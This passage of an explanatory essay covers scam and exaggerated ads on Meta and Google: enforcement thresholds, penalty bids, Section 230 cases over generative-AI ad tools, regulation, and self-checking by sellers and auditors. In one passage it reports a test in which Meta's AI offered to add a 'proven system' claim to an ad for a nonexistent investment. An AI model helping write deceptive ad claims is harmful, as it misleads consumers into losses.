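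If the limit did constrain the team, it would have pushed it to set a high threshold for blocking ads. The manager noted that the allowance covered honest ads blocked by mistake as well as scams, so the team could have stopped the most scams by blocking only the ads it was surest about. The allowance was about 4 percent of the $3.5 billion that Meta was earning every six months from its legally riskier scam ads. The team could have blocked ads worth more than the allowance, because Meta can sell a blocked ad's space to the next bidder.

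A lower threshold would not have caught some scam ads, because Meta's written rules did not cover them. Singapore's police gave the company 146 examples of scams aimed at people there, and Meta's staff found that only 23 percent broke its policies. The rest violated "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter." These included promotions for fake concert tickets and job ads from people posing as large technology companies. In April 2025, staff found $250,000 worth of crypto scam ads from an account that claimed to belong to Canada's prime minister, and noted that current policies would not flag the account. Stone said Meta removed those ads for other reasons.

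An AI checker that applied such rules perfectly would have approved about 112 of the 146 Singapore examples. Those approvals would count as correct in a test scored against Meta's policy.

### Penalty bids

In 2024 Meta began to charge suspected fraudsters more if they did not meet its threshold for a ban. These higher charges appear in the documents as "penalty bids."

Suppose a suspect advertiser bids $12 for an ad space in an auction where the winner pays just enough to beat the next bid. The platform penalizes the suspect by counting only 75 percent of its bid, or $9. That still beats an honest bid of $8, but the suspect must pay $10.67 instead of $8, because 75 percent of $10.67 is $8. Reuters doesn't give the size of Meta's penalty, and real ad auctions are more complicated.

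| Best honest bid | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| $10, in three auctions | The suspect wins and pays $10 each time | The honest advertiser wins and pays $9 each time |
| $8, in one auction | The suspect wins and pays $8 | The suspect wins and pays $10.67 |
| All four auctions | The platform earns $38 and shows four suspect ads | The platform earns $37.67 and shows one suspect ad |

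The penalty removes three of the four suspect ads, and the platform's revenue falls by about 1 percent. This fits Stone's statement that the aim was to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that in the following months tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue. With different bids, the penalty would raise revenue. If the best honest bid were $10 in one auction and $8 in the other three, the platform would earn $41 with the penalty and $34 without it.

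When the platform is unsure whether an advertiser is a fraudster, charging a penalty is easier to defend than doing nothing. A penalty costs an honest advertiser less than a ban would, so the platform can use it at a lower probability of fraud. But because the penalty works by reducing the advertiser's profit, the scams that survive will tend to be those that take the most from each victim. The platform also collects more from each suspect ad that still wins an auction, so it has less reason to find out whether the advertiser is a fraudster.

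Penalty bids also complicate the 19-to-1 ratio, because when Meta doesn't ban an advertiser, it often imposes a surcharge instead of doing nothing. Suppose the surcharge prevents half the harm a fraudster would do and does an honest advertiser a tenth of the harm a ban would. Replacing the surcharge with a ban then prevents only the other half of *H* and adds nine-tenths of *B*. A 95 percent threshold for bans would imply that *B* is about 10.6 times *H*.

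Meta used the surcharge on at least one of its top 200 advertisers, Beijing Tengze Technology. In 2024 it found that more than half the company's ads broke Meta's rules on deceptive practices, but it kept the company as a customer and charged it more. Meta told Reuters that it later cut ties with the company but did not say when. A reporter who tried to visit the company's registered address found that the address did not exist.

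### The China team

The best evidence that revenue affected enforcement comes from China, where Meta tightened its checks and then loosened them. Chinese companies can't reach their own public through Meta, but in 2024 they spent more than $18 billion on it advertising to people abroad. Meta calculated that about 19 percent of that money came from ads for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content.

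Meta set up a team to deal with the problem. In the second half of 2024, the banned share fell from 19 to 9 percent. After a change of strategy and what one document called "follow-up from Zuck," Meta asked the team to pause. It later disbanded the team and lifted a freeze on new Chinese agencies. By the middle of 2025, the banned share had risen to about 16 percent.

Stone said the team was always meant to be temporary. He said Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, did not order its closure and had given instructions to redouble efforts against scams everywhere. According to Stone, Meta blocked or removed 46 million ads submitted through its Chinese partners over 18 months, usually before anyone saw them.

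Fraudsters may have found new methods, so the closure may not explain the whole rise from 9 to 16 percent. Still, the earlier fall to 9 percent shows that Meta could detect far more than it had been stopping, so the limits of automated checking can't account for the difference.

According to another document, Meta's staff found 800 accounts in May 2025 that had run $28 million worth of rule-breaking ads in a month. More than three-quarters of the spending came from accounts held by Meta's agency partners. A staff member asked whether Meta would punish the agencies, and a colleague said no, because "the revenue impact is too high." The team instead proposed closing accounts responsible for $2.8 million of the ads, and first checked that the staff responsible for ad growth did not object. Stone said that the figures were not final and that Meta removed many dozens of accounts.

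Those agency accounts also had special protection. When Meta's systems flagged one of their ads, it stayed up until a person reviewed it, which could take days or never happen. According to one document, the delay gave scammers enough time to reach a huge audience.

### Whether Meta met its target

In late 2024 Meta estimated that 10.1 percent of that year's revenue, or about $16 billion, would come from ads for scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods. It also estimated that it showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, which brought in about $7 billion a year, or roughly $1.28 per thousand ads shown. Meta spokesman Andy Stone called the 10.1 percent figure "rough and overly-inclusive" and said that Meta later found the true share was lower, because the estimate had counted many legitimate ads. He declined to give the new figure.

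Meta planned to cut the share to 7.3 percent by the end of 2025, 6 percent by the end of 2026 and 5.8 percent in 2027. It has not published a figure that would show whether it met the first target. Even meeting it would have reduced the money involved only modestly, because Meta's revenue rose from $164.5 billion in 2024 to $201 billion in 2025. At 10.1 percent, the 2024 total is $16.6 billion. If the share had averaged 7.3 percent throughout 2025, the total would have been $14.7 billion, about 12 percent less.

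Stone said in November 2025 that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58 percent in 18 months. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says the company removed more than 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92 percent of them before anyone reported them. According to The Record, verified advertisers brought in 70 percent of Meta's ad revenue by March 2026, and the company wanted to reach 90 percent by the end of the year. Asked why it was not aiming for 100 percent, Meta said that verification works best as one layer among several. Its staff had planned to announce in 2025 that the company would verify every advertiser, but its leaders changed their minds. Meta estimated that universal verification would cost about $2 billion plus up to 4.8 percent of revenue.

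A 58 percent fall in user reports means people are seeing fewer scams if they still report the same proportion of those they see, but some may have stopped reporting because their earlier reports brought no action. In a passage on unpaid posts that lure people into scams, Meta's threat report warns that platforms can't rely on user reports alone because many people don't recognize the posts as scams.

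The threat report also describes how scammers adapted. Reports about the most frequently impersonated celebrities fell by more than 80 percent, with help from Meta's detection systems. Scammers then switched to posing as doctors, financial advisers and other local professionals, whose identities are harder to check. Users who would recognize a fake celebrity may not report these ads because they have no reason to suspect the person is fake.

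### Comparing platforms

Google's and Meta's figures measure different things. Google stopped 99 percent of the ads it caught before anyone saw them, according to the 2025 safety report described earlier. Meta's 92 percent is the share it removed before anyone reported them, so an ad that a million people saw would still count if Meta removed it before anyone reported it.

| Published figure | What outsiders would need to know |
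|---|---|
| Meta removed 159 million scam ads in 2025 | How many scam ads it never removed |
| Meta removed 92% of those before any user report | How many people saw them first |
| User reports of scam ads on Meta fell 58% in 18 months | Whether people still report as many of the scams they see |
| Google blocked or removed 8.3 billion ads in 2025 | How many bad ads it missed, and how many good ones it blocked |
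| Google suspended 39 million advertiser accounts in 2024 | How many belonged to fraudsters, and how many of those came back |

Google's total in 2023 was 12.7 million, according to PPC Land, so suspensions roughly tripled in a year. This increase also makes the number hard to interpret, because Google may have become better at finding fraudsters, more fraudsters may have tried, or both.

Fraudsters choose where to spend their money, so their opinions may be more useful than any of these counts. In April 2025 Meta's staff reviewed online communities where scammers discuss their trade and concluded that it was easier to advertise scams on Meta than on Google. Propellerfish, a consultancy that Meta hired to study its Chinese business, reported that TikTok was "stricter" and that Google required thorough identity checks. Both findings concern the platforms' reputations, and Propellerfish's applies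 only to advertisers in China.

Outside groups can at least show that ads got past the platform's review. SecurityBrief UK's *Meta removes nearly 6m scam ads after DSA reports* (2026) covers Debunk.org, a Lithuanian organization whose reports get priority under EU law. In 2025 its reports led Meta to take down 26,255 Facebook pages linked to fraud, illegal gambling and impersonation of public authorities. Debunk.org estimates that those pages had run about 5.9 million ads.

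Searching a platform's public ad library is a less reliable check. When Japanese regulators were searching Meta's library for scams, Meta's staff identified the most common search terms, ran them repeatedly and deleted the fraudulent ads they found. The documents describe the aim as making such ads "not findable" by regulators, investigators and journalists. Stone replied that this was not misleading, because Meta removed the ads from its platforms as well as from the library. The removals did protect some users, but they also made the search results look cleaner than the rest of the platform, so anyone who judged Meta by those results would have underestimated the problem.

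A better measure would be prevalence, the share of all ad views that go to scams. An independent group could draw a random sample of ad views, have experts label them and publish the result. Meta already reports prevalence for some kinds of content, such as adult nudity and sexual activity, which it put at 0.07 to 0.08 percent on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026. The company says its data on scams will become more comprehensive. In February 2026 the Stop Scams Caucus (2026), a bipartisan group in the US Congress, asked Meta for its spending on fraud prevention, the number of people working on it and its yearly response rate to complaints since 2020. Those figures would measure Meta's effort, but not how many scams people still see.

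### Lawful sellers who exaggerate

Most of these systems and statistics are about fraudsters. Larkmoor is not a fraudster, since it has a real address, ships a real capsule and gives refunds. Meta's systems might put its probability of fraud at 3 percent, which is below any of the thresholds discussed here. Larkmoor would also pass an identity check, but neither result shows whether the capsule lowers blood sugar.

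Meta's internal category of "violating revenue" mixes fraud with exaggeration, since it includes dubious health products along with scams and illegal gambling. The 10.1 percent estimate therefore doesn't measure fraud alone, and it is even less useful as a measure of exaggeration. Some companies are also hard to place in either group. Kilo grupė, the Lithuanian seller described earlier, had real products and real revenue but advertised through invented doctors.

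For an exaggerated claim, the platform can block the ad without banning the seller. That makes *B* much smaller, because an honest seller loses only the time it takes to reply or submit a new version. If a wrongful block costs $20 and a false health claim costs buyers $180, the platform should block the ad whenever the probability that the claim is false is above 10 percent.

But no threshold can separate identical ads. In the earlier example, 100 companies have the same blood sugar ad and only 30 have a good trial, so the platform would have to give every ad a 70 percent chance of being unsupported. A 10 percent threshold would block all 100 ads, and a 95 percent threshold would block none. To block only the 70 unsupported ads, the platform would have to ask each company for its trial before running the ad.

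## Whether a platform is liable for ads its AI helps write

A platform that approves an unsupported ad may also have written part of it. In Horwitz's test, Meta's AI offered to add a "proven system" to an ad for an investment that did not exist, and Meta would then have reviewed the new version to decide whether it could run. American law protects online services from most claims over what their users post. Courts have only begun to decide whether that protection covers text the service's own AI wrote.

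### What the tools do to an ad

Tushnet (2026), in *Meta’s AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*, describes three Meta tools that came up in a lawsuit over scam ads. Flexible Format chooses the images, layout and placement (such as a user's feed or a story) that Meta predicts will perform best. Dynamic Creative mixes the advertiser's pictures, videos, texts and buttons into new combinations and can show each viewer a different one. Advantage+ Creative uses generative AI to write versions of the text for different audiences, change a picture's background or add a button, such as a link to a WhatsApp group.

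If Larkmoor supplies ten pictures, ten headlines, five texts and four buttons, a tool that mixes them can make 2,000 ads (10 × 10 × 5 × 4). Some of those ads may make a claim that none of the parts makes alone, as when "Supports healthy blood sugar" appears beside the discarded insulin pen. If more people click on the version with the pen, the tool will show it more often, even though nobody at Larkmoor or Meta chose to pair the two.

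### Section 230 and co-authorship

Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law, courts can't treat an online service as "the publisher or speaker of any information provided by another information content provider." If Larkmoor posts a false claim on Facebook, a buyer can sue Larkmoor but generally can't sue Facebook for publishing it. Courts have applied this rule to paid scam ads for many years, according to Goldman's *Ninth Circuit Does More Damage to Section 230*.

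The protection covers only information from "another" provider. Under the law, anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing content is a provider of it. An ad can therefore have two providers, and a platform that is one of them loses its immunity for that ad.

Nearly every website shapes its users' content somehow, so courts need a test for when a site loses its immunity. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, set one in *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008). A site becomes a co-developer of content if it "contributes materially to the alleged illegality." The court explained that a site can correct spelling and remain immune. But if a user writes that someone did not steal a painting and the site deletes the word "not," the site has made the sentence defamatory and is no longer immune.

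### When Meta's AI writes the ad

Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining magnate, sued Meta over Facebook ads that falsely showed him endorsing cryptocurrency schemes. In June 2024, Judge Casey Pitts refused to dismiss the case (Stempel, *Meta must face Australian billionaire Forrest's US lawsuit*). Forrest alleged that Meta "ultimately determines what the completed, paid-for ads will look like," according to a later opinion quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). Judge Pitts found that Meta's role was a factual dispute, so the ruling lets Forrest try to prove that Meta helped develop the ads.

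Meta asked permission to appeal immediately, arguing that the law on ads made with a publisher's AI tools was unsettled, according to MediaPost's *Meta Battles Billionaire Over Fake Crypto Ads*. The case has not produced a final judgment. LatestLY's *Meta Faces Legal Challenge From Australian Businessman Andrew Forrest* reports that Forrest's lawyers were apparently still arguing over Section 230 in the California court in 2026.

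In *Bouck v. Meta*, scammers ran ads that showed Savita Subramanian, a Bank of America executive, promoting an investment group with returns of 30 to 40 percent a day. People who responded ended up in WhatsApp groups, where fake advisers told them to buy shares in a Chinese company. According to the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Defendant's Motion to Dismiss for Lack of Jurisdiction* (2026), the price fell from $7.90 to 15 cents once the market learned that the scammers' partners were selling. The investors say they lost more than $300 million.

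The plaintiffs alleged that the scammers had used Advantage+ Creative to make versions of the Subramanian ads. In March 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg ruled that this allegation was enough to defeat Meta's Section 230 defense at that stage, relying partly on the Reuters test. Meta's tools would not have come up with the new lines without the scammers' ideas, he wrote, but "that language is still the creation of Meta." Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, suggests that on one reading, Section 230 would rarely cover anything new that a generative model writes.

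On the same day, Judge Seeborg dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*, a similar case in which the plaintiffs focused on how Meta's algorithms spread the ads. He held that the targeting tools were "content neutral on their own," according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Cases Put Social Media Platforms at Securities Fraud Risk*. Meta had only helped the scammers find an audience for ads whose content they had chosen.

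The table shows how these rulings apply to Larkmoor's capsule. The last column is a prediction because no court has ruled on this kind of health claim.

| What the platform's tool does | Example | Source of the false claim | Does Section 230 protect the platform? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects spelling | "Clinicaly shown to lower blood sugar" becomes "Clinically shown to lower blood sugar" | Larkmoor | Almost certainly |
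| Chooses the audience | It shows the same line to people interested in diabetes | Larkmoor | Probably, under *Suddeth* |
| Rewrites a headline | "Clinically shown to lower blood sugar" becomes "Lower blood sugar, backed by science" | Larkmoor, in the tool's words | Unclear |
| Invents a benefit | "Contains an ingredient studied for its effect on blood sugar" becomes "Lower your blood sugar without medication" | The tool | Probably not |

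The rewritten headline is the hardest case. Under the 2008 test, Meta could argue that the ad was just as false before its AI rewrote the headline. *Bouck* and *Forrest* are less favorable to Meta, because under both, changes that make a false ad more effective may contribute to its illegality. Targeting may not always be neutral for health claims either. The FTC considers how an ad's audience would understand it, so an algorithm that shows a vague line about blood sugar mainly to people with diabetes could change what the ad conveys.

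### Creator or contributor

In June, Judge Seeborg dismissed *Bouck* under a 1998 law that bars large state-law class actions over false statements that lead people to buy listed securities. The plaintiffs had overcome Meta's Section 230 defense by arguing that Meta had made some of the false statements. Meta replied that this made the case a securities case, and the judge agreed. He dismissed it without prejudice, so the plaintiffs may still bring a new claim. In July another judge dismissed two related suits for the same reason, and those investors have appealed, according to Mealey's *Investors Appeal Dismissal Of SLUSA Claims Against Meta* (2026).

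Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, three lawyers at the firm Katten, call the March reasoning unprecedented because the judge said the ads could be Meta's own creation. He could have reached the same result by finding that Meta had contributed to someone else's ads. A creator may have to answer for its own false statement, rather than for helping with another person's fraud.

The securities law wouldn't help a platform that invented a health claim about a capsule, because the customer isn't buying a listed share. Someone suing over such a claim would still have to prove that the platform's words were false and caused a loss. That could be difficult if Larkmoor's own page made the same claim.

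### What an automated reviewer knows

Plaintiffs who get past Section 230 must still prove that the platform did something wrong. To win a claim that Meta aided a fraud, the *Bouck* plaintiffs had to show that Meta knew about it. Judge Seeborg accepted that a general awareness of scams is not enough. But he thought the Subramanian ads were so preposterous that, if they passed Meta's review, a jury could infer that Meta knew they were fraudulent. When Meta pointed out that software does the reviewing, he called this response "confounding," because Meta had chosen to use the software.

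Tushnet objects that this penalizes Meta for having automated review instead of no review. Goldman thinks the judge moved too quickly past the question of when a machine "knows" something. These objections are strong against a rule that treats a platform as knowing whatever its software has scanned, but weaker when the platform's AI also wrote the ad. Judge Seeborg suggested that Meta might have learned of the fraud when a scammer asked Advantage+ for an ad with a celebrity, a secret chat room and enormous returns. On that reasoning, Meta could not avoid the problem just by dropping its review.

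This reasoning depends on the ad being absurd. It might apply to a promise to cure a fatal disease in a few weeks, but it would be much harder to apply to "clinically shown to lower blood sugar," because nothing in that line shows that Larkmoor has never tested its capsule.

### Promises in the terms of service

In *Calise v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2024), users who said fraudulent ads had harmed them accused Meta of breaking its own terms of service, among other things. The Ninth Circuit revived their contract claims but held that Section 230 barred the others. It reasoned that if Meta had promised to "take appropriate action" against scam ads, it had a duty to keep that promise whether or not it was also a publisher.

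The court left open whether Meta had made such a promise. In September 2025 the trial judge let part of the case continue, and in January 2026 he allowed Meta to appeal on whether its terms create an enforceable obligation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Terms of Service Question in Scam Ad Suit* (2026). Judge Seeborg took a different view in *Bouck*, reading the terms as rules for users and Meta's statements about fraud as aspirational.

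In September 2026 Meta told the appeals court that its terms do not promise "the impossible task" of keeping users from ever seeing misleading content, according to MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026). The users had argued in July that Meta has the capacity to keep scammers off the platform. Both could be right, since Meta might be able to do much more than it does and still be unable to stop everything. Even if the users win, Meta could remove the promise from its terms, which would protect it from future contract claims but would not stop any false ads.

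Meta needed the judge's permission for that appeal. The Ninth Circuit held in *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (August 2026) that a company has no automatic right to appeal as soon as a judge rejects its Section 230 defense. A platform that loses an early motion must therefore usually hand over documents and answer questions under oath before an appeals court considers its immunity.

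### The 2026 lawsuits

Four other suits filed in 2026 make similar accusations against Meta. None has led to a finding that Meta is liable.

| Who sued | When and where | Main legal basis | Reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer Federation of America | April 21, Superior Court in Washington, DC | The district's consumer protection law | Meta asked the court to dismiss the case in June, and the Federation opposed this in July |
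| Santa Clara County | May 11, state court in California | California's laws on unfair competition and false advertising | No ruling reported |
| Three people who lost money to crypto scams | September 3, federal court in San Francisco | Contract, negligence, failure to warn and false advertising | No ruling as of early October |
| Rhode Island | October 22, state court in Providence | The state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act | Meta says it will fight the suit |

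Rhode Island's suit is the closest to Larkmoor's business. The state alleges that Meta "helped create, refine, and distribute" deceptive ads, including ads for ineffective or dangerous supplements, according to the Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements*). One ad in the complaint promised to reverse Alzheimer's disease in 45 days. Stanciuc reports more than 2,000 versions of it in Meta's Ad Library. That number does not show who made them, because an advertiser can generate versions with its own software and upload them. But a checker could have stopped all of them without a trial report, because no treatment reverses Alzheimer's.

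Rhode Island wants money, a court order requiring Meta to deal with scam ads, and a monitor to oversee compliance. Meta calls the suit "unfounded." Its spokesperson, Andy Stone, said the attorney general had refused to discuss how Meta protects Rhode Islanders and had hired a private law firm "to concoct a lawsuit" that ignores the company's work against scams. His examples of that work include removing scam ads, verifying more advertisers, and warning users about suspicious friend requests (Horwitz and Paul, 2026, *Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising*).

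Santa Clara County accuses Meta of helping to create scam ads with AI, according to *People of the State of California v. Meta* by BLB&G, the county's outside lawyers. The county also alleges that Meta's algorithms steer deceptive ads toward people who have clicked on scams before. Under *Suddeth*, the targeting claim alone would probably fail if it treated Meta as responsible for other people's ads, so the county has good reason to include the AI claim.

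The plaintiffs in the San Francisco case make both accusations too. *Meta Crypto Scam Ads Class Action Lawsuit* (Levine, 2026) reports that one plaintiff says she moved more than $225,000 to fake trading platforms. One also says that Meta reviewed a scam ad she had reported and left it up. Because the plaintiffs lost cryptocurrency rather than money in listed shares, they may avoid the law that ended *Bouck*.

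The Consumer Federation relies more on what Meta told the public. It says Meta misled people into believing that it vets every ad, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Accused of Promoting Scam Ads to Mislead Facebook Users* (2026). That argument could avoid Section 230 because Meta wrote those statements itself. But in September a federal judge dismissed a similar suit, which accused Google of falsely advertising its app store as safe. The judge found that Section 230 barred the claims but allowed the plaintiffs to revise them, according to Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*.

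Meta has also argued that the Federation can't sue in that court because of the terms of service users accept, according to the Federation's own account, *Meta's Response to CFA's Lawsuit* (Winters, 2026).

### The FTC's notice

Regulators could also write a rule for platforms instead of leaving the question to courts. On September 24, the FTC (2026) asked for public comment on whether its rule against impersonating governments and businesses should also cover platforms' role in promoting such scams. The agency is particularly interested in ad-optimization tools, which it said have helped scammers take billions of dollars from consumers while letting technology companies "internalize the revenue but externalize the risk," according to Law360's *FTC Eyes Tech Cos.' Profits In Fight Against Online Scam Ads*.

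The notice could lead to new requirements for platforms whose ad systems help these scams reach people (McDermott, 2026, *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Rule to Crack Down on Platform Facilitation*). But it is an advance notice, which comes before a proposal and contains no rule text. The FTC would still have to draft a rule, take comments on it and adopt a final version. The existing impersonation rule took more than two years from the same stage. If the FTC adopts a new rule, it could seek civil penalties from platforms that break it, as it can under the reviews rule.

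An FTC rule can't override Section 230, so a platform would probably still argue that the scammer alone wrote the ad. LeadClick used that defense against the FTC and lost because it had helped develop its affiliates' content. The rule might also do little about exaggerated claims. An ad that pretends to come from Bank of America impersonates a business, but Larkmoor advertises under its own name.

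### European and British duties

European Union law depends less on who wrote a particular ad. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform isn't liable for illegal content it hosts if it doesn't know about the content, or if it acts quickly once it finds out. The largest platforms must also assess and reduce the risks their services create, including those from their advertising systems. The European Commission can therefore fine one of these platforms for weak safeguards without proving that it helped write an ad. The Commission's preliminary finding against Meta in December is based on these duties.

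European courts may also withdraw the hosting exemption from liability more readily when a platform helps with an ad. In *L'Oréal v. eBay* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice held that eBay could lose the exemption by optimizing how sellers presented their offers or by promoting those offers. Unlike the Ninth Circuit's test, this one can be met even if the platform's help didn't make the offer illegal. Later rulings have been more lenient about automated recommendations, and it isn't clear how the court would treat a tool like Advantage+. In November 2025, EU negotiators also agreed on payment rules that would make a platform reimburse banks for some refunds to scam victims if it failed to remove the fraudulent content after being told about it.

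In the United Kingdom, the Online Safety Act 2023 requires the largest social media and search companies to have proportionate systems for keeping users from encountering fraudulent ads. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine companies up to 10 percent of their worldwide revenue and must write a code of practice on these duties. The Act defines fraudulent ads by reference to criminal offenses such as fraud. If an honest seller made a health claim on weak evidence, the Advertising Standards Authority would more likely handle it.

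### Whether liability would make platforms more careful

Supporters of liability usually argue that platforms would stop more false ads if they had to pay for the harm, while opponents object that platforms would also block lawful small advertisers. The threshold formula can show how both might happen.

In the earlier example, blocking an honest advertiser costs the platform $950. Leaving a dishonest one alone costs the platform $50, and that advertiser takes $2,800 from users. If courts also make the platform pay an average of *D* dollars for each dishonest advertiser it leaves alone, it will block an advertiser when the probability that the advertiser is dishonest is above 950 / (1,000 + *D*).

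| What the platform pays on average | *D* | Block above |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | 95% |
| A tenth of users' losses | $280 | 74% |
| Half of users' losses | $1,400 | 40% |
| All of users' losses | $2,800 | 25% |
| Three times users' losses | $8,400 | 10% |

The best threshold in that example, counting everyone's losses, was 40 percent. A platform that paid for all of its users' losses would set the threshold too low, because it would not pay the $950 that an honest advertiser loses when wrongly blocked. A platform that paid for about half of its users' losses would set it about right. The amounts are invented, but they suggest that some liability would help and that too much could hurt honest sellers. Santa Clara County is seeking tripled remedies in some circumstances, according to BLB&G's *Santa Clara County Counsel Files Landmark Civil Prosecution Taking On Meta’s Role* (2026). Tripling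 would be excessive if victims recovered every time, but reasonable if they recovered only one time in six, because the platform would then pay half of their losses on average (3 × 1/6).

Victims recover far less than half their losses from platforms, and none of the rulings described here has made Meta pay for a scam ad. Still, Meta could face a large penalty under state consumer law. Horwitz and Paul report that the day before Rhode Island sued, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for misleading consumers about data privacy. That is more than Meta once expected to earn in 2024 from ads for scams and banned goods.

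Fixed penalties would be especially hard on small businesses. Suppose a platform's only cost for leaving a dishonest advertiser alone is a $1,000 penalty. The platform would block an advertiser worth $50 in revenue once the chance of dishonesty reached 5 percent, but it wouldn't block one worth $5,000 until the chance reached 83 percent. Damages that rise with the harm would treat small and large advertisers more evenly.

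Santa Clara County alleges that fraudulent ads flood Meta's auctions and raise costs for legitimate small firms, according to Index.vn's *Santa Clara County Sues Meta in Landmark Civil Prosecution*. A stricter platform might wrongly block some of these firms while making ads cheaper for the rest. The form of the penalty also affects them. Taiwan fined Meta for running scam ads from unverified advertisers, and an honest firm can respond to that kind of rule by proving who it is.

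Holding a platform liable only for what its AI writes would threaten small sellers less than holding it liable for every ad. Meta could reduce its exposure by switching off text generation for health products, or by limiting the tool to rearranging what the advertiser supplied. Larkmoor could still buy ads, but it would have to write its own headlines. Scammers could also write their own, or use another company's model, so this rule would do little to stop them. It would help most with sellers who submit a cautious line and accept a stronger one because the platform suggested it.

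## Who should choose and pay the checker

Sellers can check their own claims in ways that platforms, regulators and courts can't. Larkmoor has the full report of its ingredient study and knows what is in its capsule, while a platform sees only the ad. Larkmoor can also stop a claim before anyone reads it, whereas the FTC usually acts after people have bought the product. American law requires sellers to have evidence before they advertise, so someone at Larkmoor has to review its claims anyway. An AI agent can now do much of that work for every headline, at little cost.

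An outside checker would lack some of these advantages. It would need Larkmoor's confidential files and time to learn about the product, and marketers who had to wait a week for an answer might stop asking. To condemn self-checking, critics therefore have to show both that sellers have a conflict of interest and that sellers' own checks go wrong often enough to outweigh the benefit of their better information.

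### Drug companies and brokers

Drug companies have some of the most thorough self-checks. Before a prescription drug ad runs, a medical reviewer, a lawyer and a regulatory specialist, all paid by the company, typically compare it with the drug's approved label and the studies the ad cites. The industry calls this medical, legal and regulatory review.

When the company first uses the ad, it must also send a copy to the FDA on Form 2253. Latham & Watkins' *FDA Begins Crackdown on Direct-to-Consumer Pharmaceutical Advertising* describes the review of these submissions as one of the agency's few means of surveillance. The FDA receives thousands of packages every month, according to Buntz's *Why FDA's Elsa AI tool was inevitable* (2025).

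The FDA's letters to drug companies are a poor measure of how well the companies review their ads. The FDA says it sent one warning letter about drug ads in 2023 and none in 2024. It sent more than 50 letters in 2025, according to EMARKETER's *Pharma TV ads face rising FDA enforcement* (2026). Company reviewers are unlikely to have become so much worse in a year. Fierce Pharma's *Real Chemistry debuts AI tool to stay on top of FDA's torrent of marketing letters* counts 51 letters dated September 9, 2025, the day President Trump told the agency to rein in drug advertising. In many letters, the FDA objected to distracting images during the part of a commercial that lists the drug's risks, so a company could have verified every fact in its ad and still received a letter.

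Company reviewers also have less control over an interview than over a script. In a television appearance, the gymnast Simone Biles, a spokesperson for the drug company Arcutis, discussed the benefits of its drug Zoryve but not the risks. The FDA objected, according to RAPS's *FDA hands Arcutis an untitled letter for Good Morning America segment*.

Better figures exist for stockbrokers. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the American brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, requires a qualified supervisor at each firm, called a registered principal, to approve most ads for retail customers before use. Firms must also file certain kinds of material with FINRA, whose staff review every filing. A principal has already approved each filing, so the results show how often an outside reviewer rejects what the firm's own checker passed. The table gives these results for 2023 to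 2025, from FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026).

| Material filed with FINRA | Filings | Share that broke the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Filed before use by firms in their first year | 1,295 | 69% |
| Fund rankings and comparisons, filed before use | 1,315 | 13% |
| Everything filed before use | 4,501 | 24% |
| Everything filed after first use | 172,898 | 10% |

These percentages don't measure the share of violations that principals missed, because FINRA doesn't know what the principals rejected. A principal who approved 90 violations might have stopped ten others or a thousand. The rules also require ads to be fair and balanced, so a filing can break them without containing a false statement.

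The difference between new and established firms is more informative. First-year firms account for 889 of the roughly 1,080 violations among filings made before use. Their principals had approved everything in those filings, and FINRA rejected more than two-thirds of it. Larkmoor, with one compliance employee, is probably more like these firms than like a large drug company.

In July 2026, FINRA proposed letting firms decide which retail communications need a principal's approval before use. Firms would weigh factors such as the product's complexity, the preparer's qualifications and the firm's past problems. FINRA proposed the change partly because of the speed and volume of AI-generated material. Firms would remain responsible for everything they published, and FINRA expects no material loss of investor protection. The comment period closed on September 11.

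In *Sarthak Gupta Comment On Regulatory Notice 26-14*, Gupta thinks the debate is about the wrong question. When a model drafts ten thousand messages, "reviewing any one of them is theater," Gupta writes, and firms should instead show that they control the system that produces them. Gupta is right that reviewers learn little about the other 9,999 messages from reading one, but they would learn a good deal from a random sample of several hundred, including whether the firm controls the system.

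### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on checkers chosen and paid by the firms they check comes from audits of industrial pollution. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required some of its dirtier plants to hire an outside auditor each year to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. As safeguards, the regulator could disqualify an auditor for false reports, and no audit firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

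Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system on 473 plants over two years. About half the plants, chosen at random, continued to hire their own auditors. For the rest, the researchers and the regulator made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, or about $900.
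- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to remeasure a random 20 percent of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'.

Plants that hired their own auditors paid them about 24,000 rupees on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so some auditors probably skipped some of the measurements.

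Under the old system, auditors reported that 84.5 percent of readings were within the legal limit. When engineers remeasured the same pollutants at the same plants, only 55.7 percent of their readings were. Auditors also tended to report figures just under the limit. For particulates, a form of air pollution, 73 percent of the auditors' readings fell between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, compared with 19 percent of the engineers'.

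The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Assuming auditors never reported a clean reading as dirty, they reported about 65 percent of dirty readings as clean under the old system and 14 percent under the new one. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so better auditors joining the new system can't explain the improvement.

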